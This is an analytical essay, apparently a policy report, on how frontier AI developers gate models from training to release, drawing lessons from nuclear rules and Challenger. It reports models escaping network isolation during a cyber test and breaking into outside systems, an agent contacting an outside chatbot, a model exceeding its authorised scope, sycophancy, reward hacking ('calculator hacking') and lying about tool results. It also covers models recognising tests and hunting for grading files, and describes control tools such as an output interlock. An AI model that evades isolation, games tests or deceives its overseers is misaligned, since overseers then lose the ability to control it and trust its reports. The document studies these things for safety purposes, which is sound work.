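Challenger counts against the simplest form of the execution view, since inspectors had found the damage and reviewers had discussed it many times. The exposure view also explains only part of the case. Flights did reveal the fault, as that view would predict, but finding it did not save the crew because NASA kept accepting the fault.

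### Fixed prohibitions and judged exceptions

With a fixed prohibition, nobody has to win an argument for delay when there is pressure to proceed. Operators with a broken diesel generator, for example, don't have to prove that starting the reactor would be dangerous. But a prohibition covers only the conditions someone thought to list, and it treats trivial and serious faults alike. People can also rewrite it when it becomes burdensome, as AI developers have done with some of their commitments to pause.

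Needless holds cost money and can sometimes reduce safety. The older reactor rule would have delayed the startup in the example by 30 hours. A 1,000-megawatt plant selling electricity at an invented $40 per megawatt-hour would lose $1.2 million in sales over that time. With the invented risk figures used earlier, starting without the pump for those 30 hours would add about a 1 in 7 million chance of core damage. If an accident cost $100 billion, the expected loss would be about $14,000. A shut-down reactor still needs cooling, so waiting also has risks, as the loss of cooling at River Bend shows.

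These figures strongly favor an exception, since the hold would be justified only if the true added risk were nearly 90 times the estimate. But estimates of rare disasters can be that wrong. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the managers' figure was more than 1,000 times too low.

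An exception granted on judgment is only as reliable as the risk estimate behind it, which often comes from people who would like to proceed. Experience corrects that estimate slowly. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100 per flight, six flights under a waiver would all succeed about 94% of the time, so six successes do little to distinguish that risk from one of 1 in 100,000.

The reactor rule guards against this better than NASA's waivers did. Its exception expires after a set time, so the plant must repair the fault or shut down, whereas NASA could waive the same constraint for flight after flight. The exception also doesn't cover the equipment that matters most during startup, and the regulator's inspectors don't work for the plant. These safeguards limit how long a plant can rely on a mistaken risk estimate, though they don't make the estimates correct. The rule is weakest in letting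 plants reuse old assessments, because after several safe startups without a pump, staff may come to see its absence as normal.

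## The gates on an AI model from training to release

AI developers mostly write their own rules, judge whether they have met them, and can change them, whereas American reactor operators follow rules that a regulator has approved and its inspectors enforce. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons. They apply it as a model moves from training to testing with tools or network access, then to internal deployment, limited release and general release. At each step, the model can act on more systems or more people can misuse it.

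### How a capability threshold works as an entry condition

Most gates in other fields look for something broken or missing. A capability threshold looks for an ability that would make a model dangerous even if it worked as designed. The developer defines the ability and tests for it. If the model has it, the developer must put extra safeguards in place before the next transition. A model can therefore get through in two ways:

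transition allowed = ability below the threshold, or required safeguards in place

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

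On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on recent tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

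As under the reactor rules, the burden of proof at OpenAI fell on those who wanted to proceed, since doubt was enough to trigger the hold. But staff were already working with Astra when the results came in. Operators can test a pump before startup, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until training has produced them, so a gate on development will tend to catch a model partway through development.

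One remedy is to design the tests to raise an alarm before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in method. A model that passed the tests was supposed to need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. If Anthropic tested again after every fourfold increase, the model would still be below that level by a factor of at least 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 at the next test. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because its tests could not support such precise predictions.

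Anthropic (2026) also admits on the policy's web page that it once finished a round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The delay hardly matters by itself, but Anthropic responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed, poorer tests. The nuclear industry made much the same complaint about its rule on modes.

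Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds:

- a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons;
- it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- it has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results;
- it could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

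Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic found such lists too rigid and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. This in effect replaces a checklist with a review, which can take account of dangers nobody listed. But Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument looks like.

The research threshold has been especially hard to define. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons plausibly related to automation. For example, if computation and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the speed, it would grow 81-fold in a year, which would normally take two.

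In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the doubling test would not be met if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stayed the same. This fits the threshold's purpose of detecting runaway acceleration. It also means that models could take over a large part of the research without crossing the threshold through this test.

Anthropic has sometimes acted without waiting for a clear result. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier research threshold, but said such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. A developer that applies a safeguard whenever a model comes close to a threshold depends less on the accuracy of the test.

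Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels. The company now also tracks lower levels as an early warning, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*.

### When testing is the dangerous state

Several tests of AI models in 2026 did real harm. In July, during an internal test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other organisations. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a gate at release would never have examined it.

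OpenAI later disclosed other cases, including the hacking of an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In November, California sued the company. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

A test of hacking skill is risky because the model is told to attack something, and any gap in the isolation can turn the exercise into a real attack. OpenAI gives other reasons for strict controls at this stage. The models have not yet had all the safety training and reviews that a release requires. Researchers also sometimes use larger set-ups than the public does, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI used on one mathematical problem. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

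Giving a model tools or network access for a test is a transition that needs its own gate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that training the company's most advanced models is responsible only if they have no live internet access. OpenAI isolates these models in several layers and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These attempts test the barrier with a deliberate fault, which few of the older gates do.

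OpenAI has also proposed a gate on training itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats that as a long-term goal and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard when each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

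The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says that every research task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety justification. OpenAI enforces orders to stop a task with a kind of interlock called Control Room. Before a model produces any output, the software running it checks with Control Room, which blocks the output if someone has ordered a stop. Output ends within 35 seconds of the order.

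If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too. This avoids the usual weakness of an interlock, which can break without anyone noticing. But Control Room can only register that somebody approved a justification, so its value still depends on how carefully that person read the justification.

An incident on 20 September shows why developers need to be able to stop work quickly after a check finds a fault. An agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

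A model that has never had live internet access in training may use it in ways nobody has seen. The stricter the isolation gate becomes, the more of this behavior is left to find at the next gate. Outside testing also means running dangerous tests in more places. OpenAI said in August that it would give its testing partners recommended security controls for the riskier tests.

### Internal deployment

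OpenAI describes the move to internal deployment as a major change in risk. The model works in isolation inside the research environment, but once employees use it for practical work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure.

Before this transition, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and its "monitorability", or how reliably a monitor can detect misconduct from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes out its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' coding sessions to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public, and monitors all internal use of its frontier models.

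OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, "may" review the company's conclusions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The wording doesn't specify which models the group must review.

Anthropic now runs its 24-hour alignment check before a model can act through the company's internal tools, but its policy does not require it to publish an analysis before giving a model that access. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It must also discuss whether deploying the model internally still looks reasonable in its next Risk Report, a broader assessment due every three to six months.

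These duties may improve later decisions, but they can't hold back the model in question. This matters because Anthropic expects the near-term risk of sabotage to be greatest inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

### Limited and general release

In a limited release, users must be approved before they can use the model. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity, to a small group of vetted customers in a security programme. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company planned to extend access to all approved customers in the programme over the following weeks. OpenAI says its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla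 classed as high severity. Withholding the model entirely would have kept that ability from defenders as well as attackers.

Google took a similar approach with its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September it said it would withhold Argon from the public for now (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It gave the US government early access and planned to collect testers' comments before a general release.

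Before a general release, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety tests. For its most advanced models, it also uses automated attacks to test the safeguards, and publishes the results in a "system card". Outside organisations test the most capable models. Staff review the alerts that monitors raised during internal deployment to see whether the model's behaviour has changed. Internal deployment therefore serves as another test before release, as the exposure view recommends.

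Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers outside testing, access for trusted users, and the possibility that the model recognised tests or deliberately did badly on them. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several capability thresholds. Google said that the results of simulated attacks "satisfied required launch thresholds". Mowshowitz often could not tell what the reported scores meant, and a reader who doesn't know that can't judge whether passing was difficult.

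Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of any new public model that is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed, but it does not write a full Risk Report for each release. Internal experts draft the Risk Reports and colleagues criticise them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who leads the policy's implementation, make the final decisions.

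### Who can block a release and who can only advise

| Body | Role | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leadership | Makes the final decision | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | No |
| Safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Oversees safety decisions | Yes, it can delay one |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve risk assessments and release plans | Yes |
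| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors' risks | Yes, in that case |
| Outside assessors and reviewers | Test, comment and publish | No |
| US and UK government testing institutes | Test by agreement with developers | No |
| European Commission | Enforces the EU's AI Act | Not in advance, but it can demand withdrawal |

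Most of the people with a veto work for the developer or sit on its board. Where the evaluators work within the company also matters. According to a Russian technology site's report, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), Google decided to move 90 specialists who assess its models' risks from Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the models, to Global Affairs, which handles lobbying and government relations.

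Several members of the team feared losing independence and access to the developers. Helen King, who leads it, said its work, access and staffing would stay the same. A team outside the laboratory may find it easier to criticise the laboratory's models, but this one joined a department whose job includes winning over governments.

#### Outside testers

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when it reached new voluntary testing agreements with developers. The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. In September, the US government reportedly asked to test new models first.

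Governments can stop a model without a formal gate, but they may do so only after its release. El Colombiano's *¿Miedo por la IA?* reports that Washington briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models, which the company had already launched publicly in June. The government then set up a voluntary process for evaluating the most powerful models before release.

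On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

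In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

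Neither OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo nor Anthropic's outside review of its Risk Reports guarantees testers a minimum period with a model before its release. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, but this period is not tied to any particular release. Anthropic requires a full outside review when a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out important information, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of all or part of any report. Anthropic sends reviewers the report after the chief executive has approved it and within a week of giving it to the board, then asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments may come too late to affect the decision.

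Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. By design, the review does not assess whether the company's decisions were sound. Like an audit of completed surgical checklists, it can find a missing step but cannot show whether the steps were done carefully.

#### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the gravest risks and report serious incidents. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine them.

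California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state can sue over violations, but developers don't need its approval to release a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for these laws. The laws give developers a stronger reason to follow their own gates, but leave them much of the choice of where to put the gates and what counts as passing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to cover the company's duties in California and the EU, says that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including after deployment. This flexibility helps developers find new risks, but an assessment that can happen after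 deployment is not a condition for deployment.

### What the gates have stopped

AI developers held back models and training in 2026, sometimes to their considerable disadvantage. The table separates the holds that a written rule required from those the developer chose.

| Hold | Reason | Rule or discretion? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Discretion |
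| OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, August | It could not rule out the Critical level | Written rule, applied before the evidence was complete |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, August | It needed stronger safeguards after the July break-in | Mainly discretion |
| OpenAI suspended training and tests of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Discretion |
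| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September | It needed more time to meet its safety standards | Discretion, with no published threshold named |
| Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon, September | It wanted to release such capabilities gradually | Apparently discretion |
| OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers, November | Its Critical rating | A rule required safeguards, and OpenAI chose this one |

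None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns hacking, so they could not have been the reason it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. The company instead gave access to a small number of trusted organisations. Someone predicting Anthropic's decision from the written policy would have expected a general release.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a similar case. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had planned to release it in October but that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This fault was in how the model used its capabilities, while the High and Critical thresholds concern which capabilities a model has.

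In both cases, people using their discretion caught a danger that the published thresholds did not cover, which is a strength of leaving room for judgement. But a discretionary hold depends on who is in charge and how much pressure they are under, and Challenger's managers used the same freedom to keep flying.

The August hold on Astra is the best example of a written rule being applied. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that month that OpenAI was already preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, after a model in testing had reached outside systems.

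These holds are evidence against the strongest form of the view that gates are a formality, in which a developer runs the checks and releases the model whatever the results. But they don't show what share of dangerous models the gates catch. Nobody outside the developer can tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused serious harm, so some of the holds may have been false alarms. A developer also gives up less with a limited release than with a complete hold, since it can still serve selected customers and may gain a reputation for caution. The two training pauses are weaker evidence for the gates, because in both cases a model had already got out.

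### A release despite misgivings and a rewritten pledge

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the results of standard tests and a trial with some users looked good, but some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

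OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release. The testers noticed something anyway, but they had only an impression, and the measurements were favourable. Morton Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position the night before the Challenger launch, though with lives at stake. OpenAI later committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good. This gives weight to evidence that is hard to quantify, but it will also produce more false alarms if testers' impressions are often wrong.

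Anthropic, by contrast, changed its gate before the gate had held anything back. Its original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite on 24 February 2026 that dropped this as a general commitment.

Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, it said, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful one will lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

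Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He is right about the text, so the original pledge was less of a fixed prohibition than it seemed. A reactor operator who finds a rule too expensive has to persuade the regulator to change it, whereas changes to Anthropic's policy are proposed by its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer and approved by its board after consulting the trust.

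Anthropic now commits to delaying a model past the research threshold in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that it is ahead and that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained the risk, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse than theirs. Anthropic remains free to pause at other times and says it would strongly consider doing so. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

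If Anthropic holds back a model because it is ahead, it commits to doing so only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The hold can therefore end because a competitor has caught up, even if the danger that caused it remains. The reactor rule instead puts a time limit on the exception.

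## Do tests before release predict how an AI model behaves in use?

A developer that releases or holds back a model because of its test results assumes that the model will behave in use much as it did in the tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, tested this assumption in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with the rates they measured after release.

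Developers often test models with prompts chosen for their difficulty, so the results are a poor guide to how common a fault will be in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of OpenAI's difficult prompts about violence. In ordinary use, the same fault appeared in 13.7 of every 100,000 replies, about 1,200 times less often. Difficult prompts are more useful for showing how a model responds in hard cases.

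### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The study's method, deployment simulation, replaces written test prompts with real conversations:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
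4. An AI grader checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned.

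The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. The first used OpenAI's difficult prompts, which cover nine of the content categories. The researchers converted the scores on these prompts into expected rates, using the relationship between scores and real rates in three earlier models. The second method assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model.

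### How good the forecasts were

The simulation was best at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. In the nine categories that both methods covered, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). The simulation was right in all five cases where the methods disagreed.

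Three of those five cases concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts on that subject, so the prompts could not predict any change. Excluding the extremism cases, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the prompts in seven, a much smaller advantage.

A developer could not have picked out these 13 cases before release, because nobody knows then which rates will change a lot. It could only have seen how large a change the simulation predicted. Based on the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases covered by both the simulation and the prompts, and got the direction right in ten of those 12.

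Across all 20 categories and three releases, the forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for rare and common faults. But almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome, because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing would change.

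That assumption was hard to beat. The researchers had preregistered their main test, meaning that they recorded the forecasts and the scoring method before they saw the results. For each category, the score was:

loss = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real conversations in the sample, and K is the number the grader flagged. The loss is low when the actual count was likely under the forecast. The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher.

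The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
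| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A few common faults dominate the average. Excluding fabricated facts would have made the simulation more accurate on average than assuming no change, while excluding lying about tools would have put it much further behind. The simulation's forecast was useful for lying about tools, which became three times as common. A developer that assumed no change would have missed the increase. The simulation's estimate was closer to the real rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine where they changed less.

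The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence further. Williams and colleagues registered their first set on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They also corrected errors after seeing the results. The final forecasts beat the difficult prompts by a margin that would arise by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this should not count as confirmation. The March forecasts were the only ones OpenAI could have used in deciding on the release, and their margin would arise by chance 13% of the time.

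#### Where the errors came from

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. An error of that size would rarely change a release decision, but the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, which could have changed one.

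The researchers looked for the cause of such errors by simulating GPT-5.4 again with conversations from its own release. Because these were the right conversations, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product, which explained most of the largest errors. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold.

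Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was a difference in the software that ran the model, which they have since fixed. Only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked. The two sources of error sometimes cancelled each other out, so removing one could make some forecasts worse.

A forecast can also be wrong because the real rate keeps changing. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. After release, OpenAI changes the standing instructions it gives a model, which may explain part of the weekly variation.

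### What "calculator hacking" shows

Unlike its predecessor, GPT-5.1 developed a habit of using its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers call this calculator hacking and class it as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT conversations across the four releases.

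When the researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found the habit. This shows that conversations with an old model can reveal a fault in a new model that the old one never had. A developer does not need to anticipate the fault or write a test for it, as long as the audit flags it as misbehaviour.

But the researchers already knew about calculator hacking and could have adjusted the audit to find it, which they could not do for an unknown fault. One success also cannot show what share of faults the audit would detect. Calculator hacking was unusually easy to find because it was the most common misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.1. A fault that appears in only a handful of replies would be a harder test.

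The later forecast for GPT-5.4 shows that finding a fault and measuring how often it occurs are separate problems. The researchers already knew about calculator hacking and had a grader for it, but they predicted that its rate would fall sharply, and it tripled.

### Can models recognise a test?

Real conversations also give a model fewer clues that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that it is being tested, in three ways. A separate copy of the model read whole transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. One monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment, and another looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the model.

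| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about graders or oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

In simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The detector labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. Its reasoning suggested it recognised traditional tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from people trying out the model or doing school assignments.

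Other models can also tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each. They scored each model on how reliably it rated a test transcript as more test-like than a real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best.

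The same study found a weakness in replayed conversations. Judges of every kind thought transcripts by Anthropic's Claude models looked more like real use than those by GPT or Gemini models. Traces of the original model remained even after another model rewrote the last nine messages. OpenAI mostly avoids this problem because it replays conversations with its own models. An outside tester who replays one company's conversations with another company's model may introduce a clue or change how realistic the test looks.

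Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) tests Beam, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company used another AI model to look for remarks about testing in Beam's reasoning and replies. In most of the safety tests, Beam made such remarks about as often as it did with prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. It made them significantly less often than a rival model, Inkling 1T.

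The exception was tests in which a user tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. Beam sometimes wrote that the user was trying to trick it, which Reflection thinks may be good behaviour.

The company warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In a biology design task, Beam and Inkling 1T were the most active of the 13 models in discussing how they might be graded or searching their surroundings for information about the test. Beam looked for files with names that suggested grading materials, but found nothing that helped. A model that shows little awareness of being tested in conversations may therefore show more when it has tools and a task to complete.

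### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test when asked and still behave as it would in use. Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise tests when asked. They argue that a model that cannot do this is unlikely to notice a test without being asked, so their scores are best read as an upper limit on how often models notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answered honestly.

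A more direct way to look for an effect is to change what a model believes. *Value Leakage* (2026) did this with a task that measures whether a model's own values bias its answers. Almost all the models became less biased when a note in the prompt said it was part of an evaluation. Models can therefore behave better when they know they are being tested, but it is unclear how often they do so in ordinary tests, because most of these models gave little sign of suspecting a test without the note.

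Some researchers instead alter a model's internal activity to make it treat a test as real use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model was then in some cases more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model's remarks about being in a test had little effect on what it did.

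These experiments are hard to interpret because altering a model can change more than its beliefs. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified 5,000 of a model's artificial neurons whose activity differed when its output mentioned being in a test. Holding these neurons at their usual activity level on other text nearly eliminated the mentions. It also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, which might suggest that its recognition of the test had been causing the refusals.

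In QwQ-32B, the model they studied most closely, the missing remarks explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. The same neurons also push the model directly towards refusing, and preserving that push restored about half of the lost refusals. Awareness that the model never put into words might explain some of the rest. Measuring only the total change would have greatly overstated the effect of the remarks.

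Recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour, but nobody can apply a standard correction to the results. The error can go in either direction. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it realises that nothing in the test is real.

A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when it passes them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rarely misbehaved in tests by Apollo Research, one of the company's outside assessors, but it also recognised tests more often. Apollo concluded that the low rates "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way, according to the news site Transformer. If such a model passes a readiness gate, a careful reviewer would have little more confidence in it than before.

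One remedy is to test the model in real work. Reflection has put Beam in charge of a vending business in its New York office, where Beam sets prices and finds suppliers. Spending limits and human approval of bank transfers keep any harm small. Such a trial is realistic but covers only one kind of work, so it is better for discovering faults than for estimating how common they are.

### Faults too rare for a test to show

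How likely a realistic test is to miss a rare fault depends on how many conversations it covers. Suppose that a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, independently each time. The chance that one conversation is free of it is 1 − p, and the chance that n conversations are all free of it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So:

P(at least one fault) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. In a simulation of 1 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 9.5% (1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000).

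| How often the fault occurs | 100,000 conversations | 1 million | 10 million | 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |

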